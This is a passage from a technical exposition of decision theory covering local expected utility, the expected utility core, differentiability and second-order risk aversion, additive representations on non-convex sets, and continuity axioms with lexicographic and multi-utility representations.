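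Machina also argued that people with smooth preferences need not be open to exploitation. If their local utility functions are increasing, they never prefer a dominated lottery, and transitivity prevents a series of swaps from leading them to one. This covers swaps between whole lotteries, but not Gustafsson's argument about plans, which applies to anyone who reverses a strict preference after mixing. The mean-variance person prefers a 50% chance of 4 to a sure 1.59, but when each is mixed half and half with 0, prefers the resulting 50% chance of 1.59 to the 25% chance of 4.

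### The part of a preference that satisfies independence

A person who violates independence may still satisfy it for many pairs of lotteries. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci define the expected utility core of a preference to isolate these pairs. F ranks at least as high as G in the core if αF + (1−α)H is at least as good as αG + (1−α)H for every lottery H and every weight α in (0, 1]. The core is transitive and satisfies independence, but it may leave some pairs unranked. It contains every other part of the preference that satisfies independence.

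Their main theorem links the core to the local utilities. For a continuous preference with a smooth V, F ranks at least as high as G in the core exactly when F's expected utility is at least as high as G's under every local utility function. The proof has two halves:

1. Suppose every local utility function favours F, or is neutral. The mixtures of F and G with H differ by α times the difference between F and G. Every step from G's mixture to F's is therefore at least neutral, and F's mixture is at least as good.
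2. Suppose F's mixture is at least as good as G's for every H and α. Choose any H and make α tiny, so that both mixtures lie close to H. The difference in their values, divided by α, approaches the difference between the expected utilities of F and G under U(x; H). That difference cannot be negative. Since H could be any lottery, this holds for every local utility function.

The core of the mean-variance preference ranks F at least as high as G exactly when F has at least as high an expected utility as G under both x − 0.1x² and 1.8x − 0.1x². These are the local utility functions at the lowest and highest possible means, μ = 0 and μ = 4. Checking these two is enough because the difference in expected local utility between two lotteries is linear in μ.

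A 50% chance of 4 has expected utility 1.2 under x − 0.1x² and 2.8 under 1.8x − 0.1x². A sure amount matches this gamble at about 1.39 under the first function and about 1.72 under the second. So a sure amount above 1.72 remains better than the gamble in every mixture, and one below 1.39 remains worse. For any sure amount between these, some mixture reverses the preference or breaks the tie. For example, the person prefers a sure 1.7 to the gamble. But if each is mixed with a sure 4, with weight 0.1 on the original option and 0.9 on the 4, the gamble's mixture is worth 3.7240 and the other is worth about 3.7224, so the preference reverses.

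Without independence, someone might prefer getting the average payoff of any lottery for certain to the lottery itself, and still like some mean-preserving spreads. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that a person dislikes all such spreads exactly when the core ranks every lottery's average, received for certain, at least as high as the lottery. This means the preference for the sure average must still hold after both are mixed with any third lottery in the same proportion.

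The theorem also implies that two popular assumptions conflict in prospect theory when its probability weighting is smooth. One is loss aversion, which gives the utility of money a kink at the reference point, so that small losses hurt more than equal gains please. The other is prudence, a preference for bearing extra risk when one is doing well rather than badly. Prudence requires the slope of every local utility function to be convex, so the slope cannot jump at the reference point as loss aversion requires. Anyone with smoothly weighted prospect theory preferences who is both risk-averse and prudent must be an expected utility maximiser.

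### A betweenness preference that no differentiable function represents

Machina described smoothness of V as equivalent to smoothness of the indifference curves, but an example from Dekel shows that V may not be smooth even when all the indifference curves are straight.

A version of it with prizes of $0, $40 and $100 uses a function f that rises continuously and strictly from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 0.6, with f(y) below y at every positive y. Its slope is zero except on a set of points whose total length is zero, and all of its increase happens on that set. Such functions exist. Suppose a person is indifferent between a chance y of $40 and a chance f(y) of $100, with nothing otherwise. In the triangle, a straight indifference line joins each such pair, and parallel lines of slope 1.5 cover the lotteries the person prefers to a sure $40. The lines never cross, so this continuous ranking satisfies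 betweenness. They all slope upward, so the person always prefers better chances of better prizes.

Suppose a differentiable V represented this ranking. Let g(y) be its value for a chance y of $40 and h(z) its value for a chance z of $100. Then g(y) = h(f(y)). Since f has zero slope at almost every y, the chain rule implies that g does too. An increasing function that is differentiable everywhere and has zero slope almost everywhere must be constant, so g would be constant. But the person strictly prefers a higher chance of $40, so no differentiable V exists.

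Machina (2000), in *Payoff Kinks in Preferences Over Lotteries*, calls the example ingenious but sees little reason, theoretical or empirical, to expect people to have such preferences. That seems right about behaviour, but the example still shows that betweenness and continuity do not imply differentiability.

Dekel also shows how to reach Machina's conclusions without a differentiable V, using the slopes of the indifference lines. His theory gives each line its own utility function. If all these functions are increasing in money, the preference respects stochastic dominance, and if they are all concave, the person is averse to mean-preserving spreads.

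### What differentiability implies about behaviour

In *On the Economic Meaning of Machina's Fréchet Differentiability Assumption*, Safra and Segal (2001) prove that differentiability implies second-order risk aversion, which means that the cost of a fair bet becomes negligible relative to the stakes as the stakes shrink. For the mean-variance person, an even chance of winning or losing t costs 0.1t², so halving the stakes cuts the cost to a quarter.

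Under rank-dependent utility, by contrast, the amount someone would pay to avoid a risk can stay proportional to the stakes however small they are. Suppose someone's utility for money equals the amount, and they square the chance of doing at least as well as each prize, as the person with circular indifference curves does. This person would pay 0.5t to avoid an even chance of winning or losing t.

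The difference affects how much insurance people buy. Suppose someone with 4 has a 10% chance of losing 2, and an insurer charges 9% more than the average payout. The mean-variance person insures only 75% of the loss. Safra and Segal prove that, under Fréchet differentiability, people buy full cover only if the last unit has no markup. The person who squares chances values each unit of cover at 0.19 and can buy it for 0.109, so they insure the whole loss, and would do so at any markup below 90%. Buying full cover at a marked-up price is therefore evidence against Fréchet differentiability, unless the buyer has some other reason, such as a lender's requirement.

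The restriction is stronger when adding the same amount to all prizes, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change preferences. The amount a person would pay to avoid a bet must then be proportional to its stakes. Under second-order risk aversion, that amount must also become negligible relative to the stakes as the stakes shrink, so it must be zero. Safra and Segal show that under these conditions the only Fréchet differentiable preference is the one that ranks lotteries by their average payout.

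The ranking with circular indifference curves is nevertheless smooth on the triangle, where the prizes are fixed and only the probabilities vary. Kinks appear when the prizes vary. Suppose the person who squares chances receives 1 in each of two events, each with chance ½. Raising one payment by a small t adds 0.25t to the value, but raising both adds t, twice the sum of the separate effects. Machina (2000) proves that rank-dependent preferences with smooth weighting have kinks of this kind at every lottery, and that Fréchet differentiable preferences never have them. Fréchet differentiable preferences can have simpler kinks, such as those that tax brackets create in the utility of income before tax.

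### Weaker kinds of smoothness

In 1987 the economists Soo Hong Chew, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra relaxed Machina's assumption to cover more theories, showing that most of his basic results need only Gateaux differentiability. This requires the approximation to work along the straight path from F to each other lottery, but not at the same rate along all paths. Rank-dependent utility with a smooth weighting function satisfies this condition, as does prospect theory. The theorem about the expected utility core also assumes Gateaux differentiability, so it applies to both theories.

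The usual definition of even this condition considers movement in every direction, but from many lotteries some directions lead to negative probabilities. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2024), in *Affine Gateaux Differentials and the von Mises Statistical Calculus*, develop a calculus that uses only movements toward other lotteries. They prove a mean value theorem to replace the path integral, and use it to derive the result about the core for lotteries over very general sets of prizes.

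Ai's theory allows V to have kinks. It requires V to be absolutely continuous along every straight path and to have at least one linear approximation at each point, whose slope in any direction lies between V's slopes on the two sides. Where V has a kink, several approximations may qualify. The path formula still holds, because a kink at a single point of a path adds nothing to the integral. The same reasoning applies to a continuous, piecewise linear utility such as the one with the security bonus. Ai defines V over payoffs in each state of the world instead of over lotteries, so the theory also covers people who care about which state occurs. It includes a model in which people do not know the probabilities and judge each option by the worst of several probability distributions.

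Machina (2005), in *'Expected utility / subjective probability' analysis without the sure-thing principle or probabilistic sophistication*, also extends the approach to unknown probabilities by assuming that preferences respond smoothly to changes in the events on which prizes depend. *Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions* (2026) combines Machina's 1982 approximation with random variation in how a person values small changes.

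## Sets of lotteries where local pieces do not fit together

For a weak order on a convex set of lotteries, neighbourhood independence implies the full axiom. If the set has a gap, the implication can fail, even for a complete, transitive and continuous ranking.

### A U-shaped set of lotteries

In the probability triangle for nothing, $40 and $100, let x be the chance of nothing and y the chance of $100. Suppose only the lotteries in a U-shaped region are available. Its base contains the lotteries with x up to 0.3 and y up to 0.4. Two arms rise from the base to y = 0.7, a left arm with x up to 0.1 and a right arm with x between 0.2 and 0.3.

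A person ranks these lotteries by y, except in the right arm above y = 0.5, where every extra point of probability counts double. A chance of 0.65 there counts as 0.5 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.8. Doubling doesn't change the order of lotteries within the right arm, so near every lottery the person prefers a higher y, and independence holds there for all mixtures that stay in the region.

Independence fails for the region as a whole. The person prefers (0.25, 0.10, 0.65) in the right arm, which counts as 0.8, to (0.05, 0.25, 0.70) in the left arm, which counts as 0.7. Mixing each lottery equally with (0.15, 0.85, 0) gives (0.20, 0.475, 0.325) and (0.10, 0.55, 0.35). Both mixtures lie in the base, where the person prefers the second.

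The proof for convex sets fails here because the straight path between the two original lotteries crosses the gap. Short steps through the base still connect them, but these steps lead first to worse lotteries and then to better ones. Transitivity therefore doesn't determine how the two original lotteries compare, as it would if every step went in the same direction.

It also matters whether each indifference set is in one piece. The lotteries that count as 0.6 form two separate pieces, one at y = 0.6 in the left arm and one at y = 0.55 in the right. If the U lay on its side, with one arm above the other, each value of y would correspond to a single segment. A person who ranked nearby lotteries by y would be indifferent along each segment and would always prefer to move up, so they would have to rank the whole region by y. Under neighbourhood independence, indifference sets in a convex set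 never split, because the indifference lines are straight and a straight line meets a convex set in a single segment.

### Independence among lotteries with their prizes in order

Restricted sets arise when theorists limit independence to certain lotteries. Rank-dependent theories require it only when the prizes keep the same order. Suppose a lottery consists of 100 equally likely tickets, and we list their prizes from best to worst. If two lists have the same prize in the same position, replacing it with another prize in both must not change the preference between the lists, provided both are still in order afterward.

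The restriction allows the Allais choices. Gamble 1 is a list of 100 prizes of $1 million. Gamble 2 has $5 million in the first ten positions, $1 million in the next 89 and nothing in the last, so the two lists agree in positions 11 to 99. Replacing those 89 prizes with nothing turns Gamble 2 into Gamble 4, but it leaves Gamble 1 with $1 million in the last position, after 89 positions with nothing. That list is out of order, so the axiom does not apply.

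Each list is a point with one coordinate per position. If any prize may appear in any position, the lists form a product set, and the ordered lists are only part of it. With two positions, for example, the product set is a square and the ordered lists are the half on one side of the diagonal.

On a product set, independence takes the form of separability across coordinates: when two lists agree in a coordinate, changing the shared value does not change their ranking. For lotteries, this is a case of translation independence, with the shared prize as the mixing partner. On a full product set with at least three coordinates, a continuous, separable weak order that always favours better prizes has an additive representation,

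V(x₁, …, xₙ) = V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ).

With two coordinates, separability requires only that a better prize make the lottery better, so theorists replace it with a stronger condition. The functions are unique up to a common scale factor and a separate additive constant for each.

When tickets are equally likely, expected utility uses the same function in every position, while rank-dependent utility multiplies one utility function by a different weight for each position. For example, someone who squares the chance of doing at least as well as each prize gives the better of two equally likely prizes a weight of ¼ and the worse one ¾.

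Green and Jullien (1988), in *Ordinal Independence in Non-Linear Utility Theory*, went further and allowed an unrelated function for each position. Their axiom says that if two lotteries have the same tail, meaning their distributions coincide above or below some prize, then changing that tail in the same way in both preserves their ranking. They proposed the theory partly to explain why people at many levels of wealth buy both insurance and lottery tickets, which rank-dependent utility does not explain.

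### An argument that does not work

In their proof, Green and Jullien cover the set of ordered lists with overlapping boxes. Inside a box, each coordinate varies freely over an interval, so the standard theorem gives an additive representation there. They then add the boxes one by one, rescaling the functions on each new box to match the existing functions on the overlap.

Wakker (1993), in *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets II. The topological approach*, found this argument in several places in the literature and identified three basic gaps in it:

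1. A function may rank lists correctly within each of two boxes but incorrectly compare a list in one box with a list in the other.
2. A new box may meet the area already covered in several separate pieces, and a rescaling that matches the functions on one piece may not match them on another.
3. A function that is additive on two sets may not be additive on their union.

Wakker illustrates the third gap with three boxes that form another U. In the first, x₁ runs from 0 to 3 and x₂ from −1 to 2. In the second, x₁ runs from 2 to 5 and x₂ from −3 to 0. In the third, x₁ runs from 4 to 7 and x₂ again from −1 to 2. The value of a pair is x₁ + x₂, except in the third box when x₂ is positive, where it is x₁ + 2x₂. This function is additive on the first two boxes together and on the last two together, but not on all three, because V₂ would have to equal x₂ in the first box and 2x₂ in the third for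 the same positive values of x₂.

The conclusion is true for full product sets, although its proof is longer than the faulty argument. The conclusion can be false for other sets, as Chateauneuf and Wakker show with rankings of pairs of numbers. In one example, a person ranks nearby pairs by their sum but prefers (−1.4, 1.6) to (1.6, −1.4), although both sum to 0.2.

A ranking like this exists on an L-shaped region, the square in which both numbers lie between −2 and 2, without the quarter in which neither is negative. A pair's value is its sum, doubled if the sum is positive and the second number is larger than the first. The first pair is worth 0.4 and the second 0.2. The pairs with positive sums lie in two separate corners of the L, so the doubling never changes how the person ranks nearby pairs. By the uniqueness result, an additive representation of the whole ranking would have to be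 a rescaled version of the sum. It would therefore make the two pairs equally good, although the person prefers the first.

### Three conditions that repair it

Chateauneuf and Wakker prove that a local additive representation extends to a whole open set if the ranking is continuous and favours better coordinates, and if three kinds of set are connected (roughly, all in one piece).

1. The interior of the set must be connected. Otherwise a chain of overlapping boxes cannot reach every part of the set.
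2. Each slice of the interior with one coordinate fixed must be connected. This prevents distant parts of the set from imposing contradictory requirements on the same value function, as the two arms of Wakker's U do.
3. Each indifference class in the interior must be connected. This prevents the ranking from stretching one part of the set relative to another, as in the L-shaped region.

The second condition fills the third gap in the faulty argument. Suppose V₁ in a new box agrees with the existing V₁ up to some value s. We can link the two places where s occurs by a chain of overlapping boxes along the slice x₁ = s. The additive functions in neighbouring boxes differ only in scale and constants, so the two versions of V₁ do too. Since they agree just below s, they must also agree just above it, so the agreement cannot end at any s.

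Similarly, the third condition ensures that equally good lists have the same total value. Within each small neighbourhood, the total is constant on each indifference class, and a function that is constant near every point of a connected set is constant on the whole set.

Chateauneuf and Wakker point out that the second and third conditions are two forms of one requirement. In an additive representation, V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ) − V = 0, so the overall value V plays the same role as the coordinates. Fixing a coordinate gives a slice, and fixing V gives an indifference class. By swapping V with a coordinate, they turn an example in which only the indifference classes are disconnected into one in which only the slices are.

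A convex set always satisfies the first two conditions but may violate the third. For example, the pairs of positive numbers that add up to more than 2 form a convex set. Ranking them by their product is the same as ranking them by ln x₁ + ln x₂. The pairs whose product is 0.8 form two separate pieces, one with x₁ larger and one with x₂ larger, because the part of the curve between them lies outside the set. Now suppose a person values each pair at its product P, except that when P is below 1 and x₁ is larger, the value is 2P − 1. Then (0.5, 1.6) is worth 0.8, but (1.6, 0.5) is worth 0.6. This ranking has an additive representation near every pair, but not on the whole set.

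The set of ordered lists satisfies all three conditions. In rank-dependent theories, additive representations therefore follow from independence among ordered lists, and independence needs to be assumed only among lists that are close together. The remaining difficulty is at the edge of the set.

Segal had already proved such a result in *Additively separable representations on non-convex sets* (1992) for open regions with three or more coordinates, also assuming connected slices and indifference classes. Chateauneuf and Wakker extended it to two coordinates and to boundary points, and showed that separability need only hold locally.

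Chew and Epstein (1989), in *A Unifying Approach to Axiomatic Non-expected Utility Theories*, used separability to bring betweenness and rank-dependent theories into one framework. Wakker pointed out that their main result relied on a false theorem. In a correction with the same main title, Chew, Epstein and Wakker (1993) used Segal's result to prove the main result with minor changes.

### Utilities that run off to infinity

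The representation may not extend to the boundary, because one of its value functions may become infinite there. In the two-coordinate version of an example by Wakker, a person ranks pairs of prizes (x₁, x₂) between 0 and 1, with x₁ at least as large as x₂, by x₁ × e^(x₂). Except at (0, 0), this gives the same ranking as ln x₁ + x₂, and any other additive representation is a rescaled version of that sum. As x₁ approaches 0, ln x₁ falls without limit. The pair (0, 0) is worse than all the others, so an additive representation would have to give it a value below every number. Yet the ranking is continuous, and the bounded function x₁ × e^(x₂) represents it.

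This could not happen on the full square if the ranking always favours larger prizes. Some pair (0, c) with c above 0 would then be exactly as good as some pair (d, 0) with d above 0, and this equality would make V₁(0) finite. No such comparison exists among the ordered pairs, because there 0 can be the better prize only in (0, 0).

For ordered lists, the problem can affect only the list with the best prize in every position and the list with the worst prize in every position. Rank-dependent utility avoids it because its value functions are multiples of one another. The worst prize, 0, is also the second prize in pairs such as (0.5, 0), so V₂ is finite at 0. V₁ is a multiple of V₂, so it is finite at 0 too.

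Green and Jullien's functions need not be multiples of one another, and Wakker shows that their lemma needs an additional axiom. The axiom rules out an infinite sequence of prizes, equally spaced in value, between two prizes. In the example, e^(−1/4), e^(−2/4), e^(−3/4) and so on form such a sequence, since they all lie above 0. Cumulative prospect theory, the later version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory, ranks gains and losses separately, so its lists form a product of two ordered sets. Chateauneuf and Wakker prove that in this case the additive representation covers every list, including the extreme ones.

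With less regular sets, the separate additive values can be infinite with opposite signs at a point where the overall value is finite. Chateauneuf and Wakker rank pairs with positive x₁ and negative x₂ by the ratio of x₁ to −x₂, so the additive values are ln x₁ and −ln(−x₂). Their region, modelled on the Eiffel Tower, narrows to a spike at (0, 0), where the ratio approaches 1. The overall value there is ln 1 = 0, but the two separate values are minus and plus infinity, so their sum is undefined.

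### When some mixtures do not exist

A set can also have gaps because it leaves out some mixtures. O'Callaghan points out that we can imagine a range of apples from less to more crispy, but no obvious path from a crispy apple to a tangy orange. He therefore assumes only that some pairs of prospects have mixtures.

*Pure Risk* gives the example of a traveller who finds a trip to Barcelona as good as $2,800, a trip to New York as good as $2,950 and a trip to Rome as good as $3,000. They value an even chance of $2,800 and $3,000 at $2,900, but they prefer an even chance of Barcelona and Rome to New York. Suppose that no available lottery mixes money and cities. The traveller can then satisfy independence within each group, but no utility function that is linear in the probabilities represents the whole ranking. Such a function would give both even-chance lotteries the same utility, halfway between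 those of $2,800 and $3,000, even though the traveller prefers the lottery over cities.

Independence would rule out this pattern if every mixture were available. We could replace Barcelona with $2,800 and then Rome with $3,000, and each replacement would have to leave the lottery equally good. But the intermediate lottery, an even chance of $2,800 or Rome, is not available.

O'Callaghan therefore strengthens the even-chance axiom to let both components change at once. If the components of two even-chance mixtures are equally good, pair by pair, then the mixtures must be equally good too. He also requires that a finite chain of available mixture paths covers the ranking between any two prospects, and that every prospect ranked between two others lies strictly between the best and worst points of some path. Without the last condition, two paths might share only one level of the ranking, and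 we could rescale their utilities separately. These conditions, together with a weak order and mixture continuity, hold exactly when the ranking has a linear utility that is unique up to its zero point and scale.

Prasad (2023), in *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint*, joins local representations over a different kind of set, one made up of stages of knowledge, such as the results of a measurement. The probabilities in a lottery and the person's preferences may both vary continuously with the stage. The person can assert a preference only over an open set of stages, because no measurement identifies a stage exactly. Two lotteries that the person cannot compare over a large set of stages may be comparable over a smaller one, which represents more precise information.

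Prasad adapts the usual axioms to this setting and shows that they no longer guarantee an expected utility representation, because at some stages the person may be unable to compare any two lotteries. He therefore assumes that around each stage the person either strictly prefers some lottery to another or is indifferent between all of them. Expected utility then represents their preferences around every stage, but the local utility functions may not combine into one. If different parts of the space rely on different pairs of strictly ranked lotteries to fix the scale of utility, the local functions may have no common scale. To join them, he needs a slightly stronger comparability condition.

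## What continuity adds, and preferences without it

Continuity serves two purposes in these theorems. The first is to extend a restricted independence axiom to all lotteries and weights. Herstein and Milnor need it for this because a ranking by an additive function can satisfy independence at every rational weight and violate it at irrational ones. The second is to guarantee, once independence holds in full, that one number per lottery is enough to describe the ranking. Neighbourhood independence needs continuity only for the second purpose, because for a weak order it extends to the whole set of lotteries without continuity.

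### When one number is not enough

The person who prefers the smaller chance of nothing, and uses the chance of $100 only to break ties, satisfies independence. Their ranking has the same two-stage form inside every neighbourhood, however small, so looking only at nearby lotteries doesn't simplify it.

No real-valued function V can represent this ranking. For each x between 0 and 1, there are two lotteries with chance x of paying nothing, one that otherwise pays $40 and one that otherwise pays $100. The second is better, so V must give it a higher value, which leaves an interval between the two values. Intervals for different x cannot overlap, because both lotteries with the smaller chance of nothing are better than both with the larger one. Each interval contains a rational number, so every x would have its own rational number, which is impossible because there are uncountably many values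 of x and only countably many rational numbers.

Two expected utilities represent this person's preferences. The first uses a utility function that assigns 0 to winning nothing and 1 to both other prizes. The second uses a function that assigns 1 to $100 and 0 to the other prizes. The person compares lotteries by the first expected utility and uses the second only to break ties. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that every weak order satisfying independence can be represented by a list of expected utilities compared in order.

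With three prizes, we can see why from the directions of moves between lotteries. Under full independence, whether a move is acceptable depends only on its direction, and combining two acceptable moves gives another acceptable one. Completeness makes every move or its reverse acceptable. Unless the person is indifferent between all lotteries, the acceptable directions therefore form a convex cone that is not the whole plane, and such a cone lies on one side of some line. Moves to the other side are unacceptable, so moves to the cone's side are improvements. If the person is indifferent to moves along the line, the ranking is an expected utility ranking. If not, they prefer one direction along the line to the other, which gives a second utility function that breaks ties.

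With four prizes, the line becomes a plane, and the same argument applies to moves within it. Each extra prize can add one level, so n prizes allow at most n − 1 levels. Fishburn (1971) gave a simple, direct derivation of these lists of utilities. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) extended the theorem to every convex set, where there may be infinitely many levels.

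A difference in value at a higher level is infinitely large relative to any difference at a lower one. For our person, removing a 0.1% chance of nothing from an otherwise sure $40 matters infinitely more than raising a sure $40 to $100. McCarthy and colleagues prove that the preference determines the number of levels needed and their order. We can still change the functions by rescaling each one, adding a constant, or adding any multiple of a higher-priority function to a lower-priority one, since the lower one matters only when the higher ones are tied.

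### Which continuity axioms imply which

For a weak order over finitely many prizes, the main continuity conditions compare as follows.

| Condition | What it requires | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Topological continuity | The lotteries at least as good as a given lottery form a closed set, and so do those at most as good | Strong continuity |
| Strong continuity | If two mixtures change together, the weights at which one is at least as good as the other form a closed set | Mixture continuity |
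| Mixture continuity | The same, with one of the two lotteries fixed, in both directions | Strong continuity, Archimedean continuity and solvability |
| Solvability | If p is better than q and q than r, some mixture of p and r is as good as q | Weak continuity |
| Archimedean continuity | If p is better than q and q than r, one mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse | None of the others |
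| Weak continuity | For any two prizes except the worst, some pair of equally good lotteries trades one prize against the other | None of the others |

Ozbek describes strong continuity as the strongest of his conditions and proves that it implies the others. For a weak order, though, strong continuity is equivalent to mixture continuity, because we can compare two changing mixtures using a fixed lottery ranked between them, as in the proof of Herstein and Milnor's theorem.

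Topological continuity is stronger than continuity along straight lines, because a ranking can be continuous along every straight line and still jump along a curve. For a fixed lottery inside the triangle, let s and t be the changes from it in the chances of $100 and of nothing. Suppose the value is s²t/(s⁴ + t²) near that lottery and 0 at the lottery itself. The value approaches 0 along every straight line into the lottery, but it is ½ at every other point on the curve t = s².

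Solvability and Archimedean continuity do not imply each other. Someone who cares only whether $100 is impossible, possible or certain satisfies solvability but violates Archimedean continuity, because no gamble between $100 and nothing is better than an even chance of $100. Conversely, suppose someone ranks a sure $40 below every other lottery with a rational chance of $100 and above every lottery with an irrational chance, and makes no other distinctions. Archimedean continuity holds because any mixture path from a lottery in the better group to one in the worse group contains members of both groups. Solvability fails because no such path passes through the sure $40, and no other lottery is exactly as good.

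Ozbek leaves open whether Archimedean continuity implies weak continuity. In general, it does not. Using the axiom of choice, we can construct a ranking without ties in which $100 is best, winning nothing is worst, and the values on every line segment, however short, come arbitrarily close to every value between the worst and the best. Archimedean continuity then holds trivially, but weak continuity fails because it requires ties.

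Under full independence, all these differences disappear because each condition is equivalent to expected utility. So is Bauch's condition, which does not involve mixing weights. With n prizes, it requires n − 1 equally good lotteries that span a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the set of all lotteries.

Bauch's theorem follows from the directions of moves between lotteries. The moves to which a person is indifferent must lie in the plane that divides improvements from losses. If they fill that plane, a second utility function has no ties to break. With four prizes, one indifferent pair can leave room for such a function. Suppose we add a voucher, and the person is indifferent between getting it for sure and getting $100 for sure. If they still minimise the chance of nothing first, they will refuse any increase in that chance in exchange for a better prize.

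For a weak order, solvability implies Bauch's condition even without independence, but the condition can hold when all the usual continuity axioms fail. Solvability also gives continuity a concrete meaning, since a person satisfies it if they are willing to make enough exact trade-offs. An experiment can only narrow down such a trade-off, because it cannot distinguish exact indifference from a very weak preference.

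### Is continuity merely technical?

Theorists often present continuity as a technical assumption made for mathematical convenience. No finite set of choices can contradict the Archimedean axiom taken alone. Someone who refuses a one-in-a-million risk might still accept a one-in-a-billion risk, and the axiom requires only that some such risk is acceptable.

Yet continuity is a substantive requirement. McCarthy and colleagues consider someone who prefers their present situation to every gamble between gaining a dollar and being tortured to death. They note that this preference violates Archimedean continuity but is commonly considered at least rationally permissible. A similar case challenges mixture continuity. Someone facing torture may prefer any chance of escape, however small, to an extra dollar, although they would rather be tortured with the dollar than without it.

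A common reply is that people do run tiny risks of death for small gains, for example by driving across town to save a few dollars. This is good evidence that most people's preferences are not lexicographic in this way, but it doesn't show that rationality forbids such preferences. There are also theoretical reasons to drop continuity. Game theorists have done so to refine Nash equilibrium, and in ethics dropping it offers a way to avoid the "repugnant conclusion" that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, happy one.

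The case for calling continuity a technical assumption is even weaker when independence holds only in a restricted form. A theorem by Lasse Mononen shows that continuity then helps determine how people must respond to probabilities.

### Cancelling only common prizes

Mononen, in *Expected Utility Without Linearity*, studies people who ignore what two lotteries have in common. Suppose one lottery pays $10 with chance 0.3, $50 with chance 0.2 and $20 with chance 0.5. Another pays $30, $25 and $20 with the same three chances. Replacing the shared $20 with $5 in both lotteries must not change the person's choice. This axiom, restricted branch cancellation, applies only when the two lotteries have the same list of chances and the shared prize differs from all the other prizes. Dong and Mononen's branch cancellation has the second condition but not the first.

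The axiom never compares a lottery with a scaled-down version of itself, as the common ratio effect does. It also says nothing about the Allais choices, because the gambles in each pair have different lists of chances. Yet for a weak order that prefers more money for certain, Mononen proves that it implies full independence if we add either of two assumptions:

- continuity in weak convergence, under which a small change in the prizes or their probabilities cannot make a lottery's rank jump;
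- respect for stochastic dominance, together with a mild condition that a strict preference survives some small shift in all the prizes.

The proof begins with lotteries that have four equally likely tickets with different prizes. Cancellation makes the tickets separable, so the person adds up a value for each ticket. Swapping the prizes on two tickets leaves the lottery unchanged, so every ticket has the same value function.

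Continuity makes a prize's value in a lottery proportional to its probability, which the axiom alone does not require. For example, an even chance of $20 and $50 is the limit of lotteries with four equally likely prizes of $20, $20 + ε, $50 and $50 + ε as ε shrinks to zero. Because the tickets with nearly equal prizes merge in the limit, a prize with chance ½ must count twice as much as the same prize with chance ¼. Repeating this argument gives expected utility for lotteries with 2, 4, 8 and more equally likely tickets, and these approximate all other lotteries.

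Prospect theory in its original form satisfies cancellation. It values a lottery at the sum of w(p)u(x) over its prizes, where w turns each probability p into a decision weight. A shared prize with the same chance adds the same amount to both lotteries, so changing it in both does not affect the comparison. But when two prizes become equal, their chances combine, and the weight of the combined chance can differ from the sum of the separate weights. The theory can then value a worse lottery more highly. Suppose that u(x) = x and that chances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 have weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. A 60% chance of $20 and a 40% chance of $30 are together worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 22. If we split the $20 prize into prizes of $19.98 and $19.99, each with chance 0.3, the value rises to 0.3 × 39.97 + 12 = 23.99, although both new prizes are below $20.

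This violates both continuity and stochastic dominance. Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman introduced in 1992, avoids both violations by making a prize's weight depend on its rank. It violates cancellation because changing a shared prize can change the ranks of the others.

Mononen uses this contrast to interpret experiments by Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger. They gave subjects a lottery with prizes of $18, $24 and a third amount x, then raised the $24 to $29 and measured how far the $18 had to fall to leave the subject indifferent. Under cumulative prospect theory, this reduction should change when x moves from below $24 to above $29, because the ranks of the prizes change. Bernheim and Sprenger found no such change, as cancellation predicts.

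They also split a 60% chance of $20 into 30% chances of $19.50 and $20.50, leaving a 40% chance of $30 unchanged. The average sure amount that subjects considered equally good fell by $0.47 (standard error $0.11). Raising the $19.50 to $20 would give a lottery that dominates the original, but it would add only $0.15 to the average payout, so subjects would probably still value the new lottery less than the original.

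This is evidence against dominance, but only suggestive evidence against continuity, since a 50-cent split is not arbitrarily small. It doesn't clearly support prospect theory either. The weights Tversky and Kahneman estimated make two 30% chances count for more than one 60% chance, so the value should have risen. A penalty for each extra prize, as in Dong and Mononen's model, fits the fall better. Mononen also notes that a review by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum reports violations of cancellation itself.

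### Preferences that leave some lotteries unranked

A single utility function cannot describe an incomplete preference, because it would rank every pair of lotteries. It takes two functions to describe the person who requires both an average payout at least as high and no greater chance of winning nothing. One assigns each prize its dollar amount, and the other assigns 0 to winning nothing and 1 to each of the other two prizes. This person considers one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under both functions.

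Shapley and Baucells proved in 1998 that independent preferences have such a multi-utility representation under suitable continuity assumptions. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) describes a version for lotteries over any compact set of prizes (roughly, a closed and bounded one), which Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004. With finitely many prizes, the representation again follows from geometry. The acceptable moves form a convex cone, which mixture continuity makes closed. Every closed convex cone is the intersection of half-spaces, and each half-space contains the moves that one expected utility function favours.

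With three prizes, the cone lies in a plane, and the representation needs at most three functions. With four prizes, the cone may be round like an ice cream cone, and then the representation needs infinitely many.

With infinitely many prizes, mixture continuity may not be enough. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* proves that it is enough when the set of lotteries has countable dimension, but that there are counterexamples for every set of uncountable dimension, such as the lotteries over all amounts of money between $0 and $100. Mixture continuity is enough in any dimension if there is also a countable list of preferred pairs such that every other preference is at most finitely many times as strong as one on the list.

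A multi-utility representation can be misleading if we use its functions one at a time. Suppose one function is the average payout, which is the same for a sure $40 and a 40% chance of $100. Someone maximising that function alone might choose the gamble, even though they strictly prefer the sure $40 because it has a smaller chance of nothing. Evren gives conditions for a representation in which every function respects all strict preferences. Whenever the available lotteries form a convex set, the ones a person might reasonably choose are then exactly those that maximise one of the functions. Evren assumes that the lotteries strictly better than a given one form an open set, and likewise for those strictly worse, instead of assuming that the lotteries at least as good as it form a closed set.

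### Two continuity axioms that force completeness

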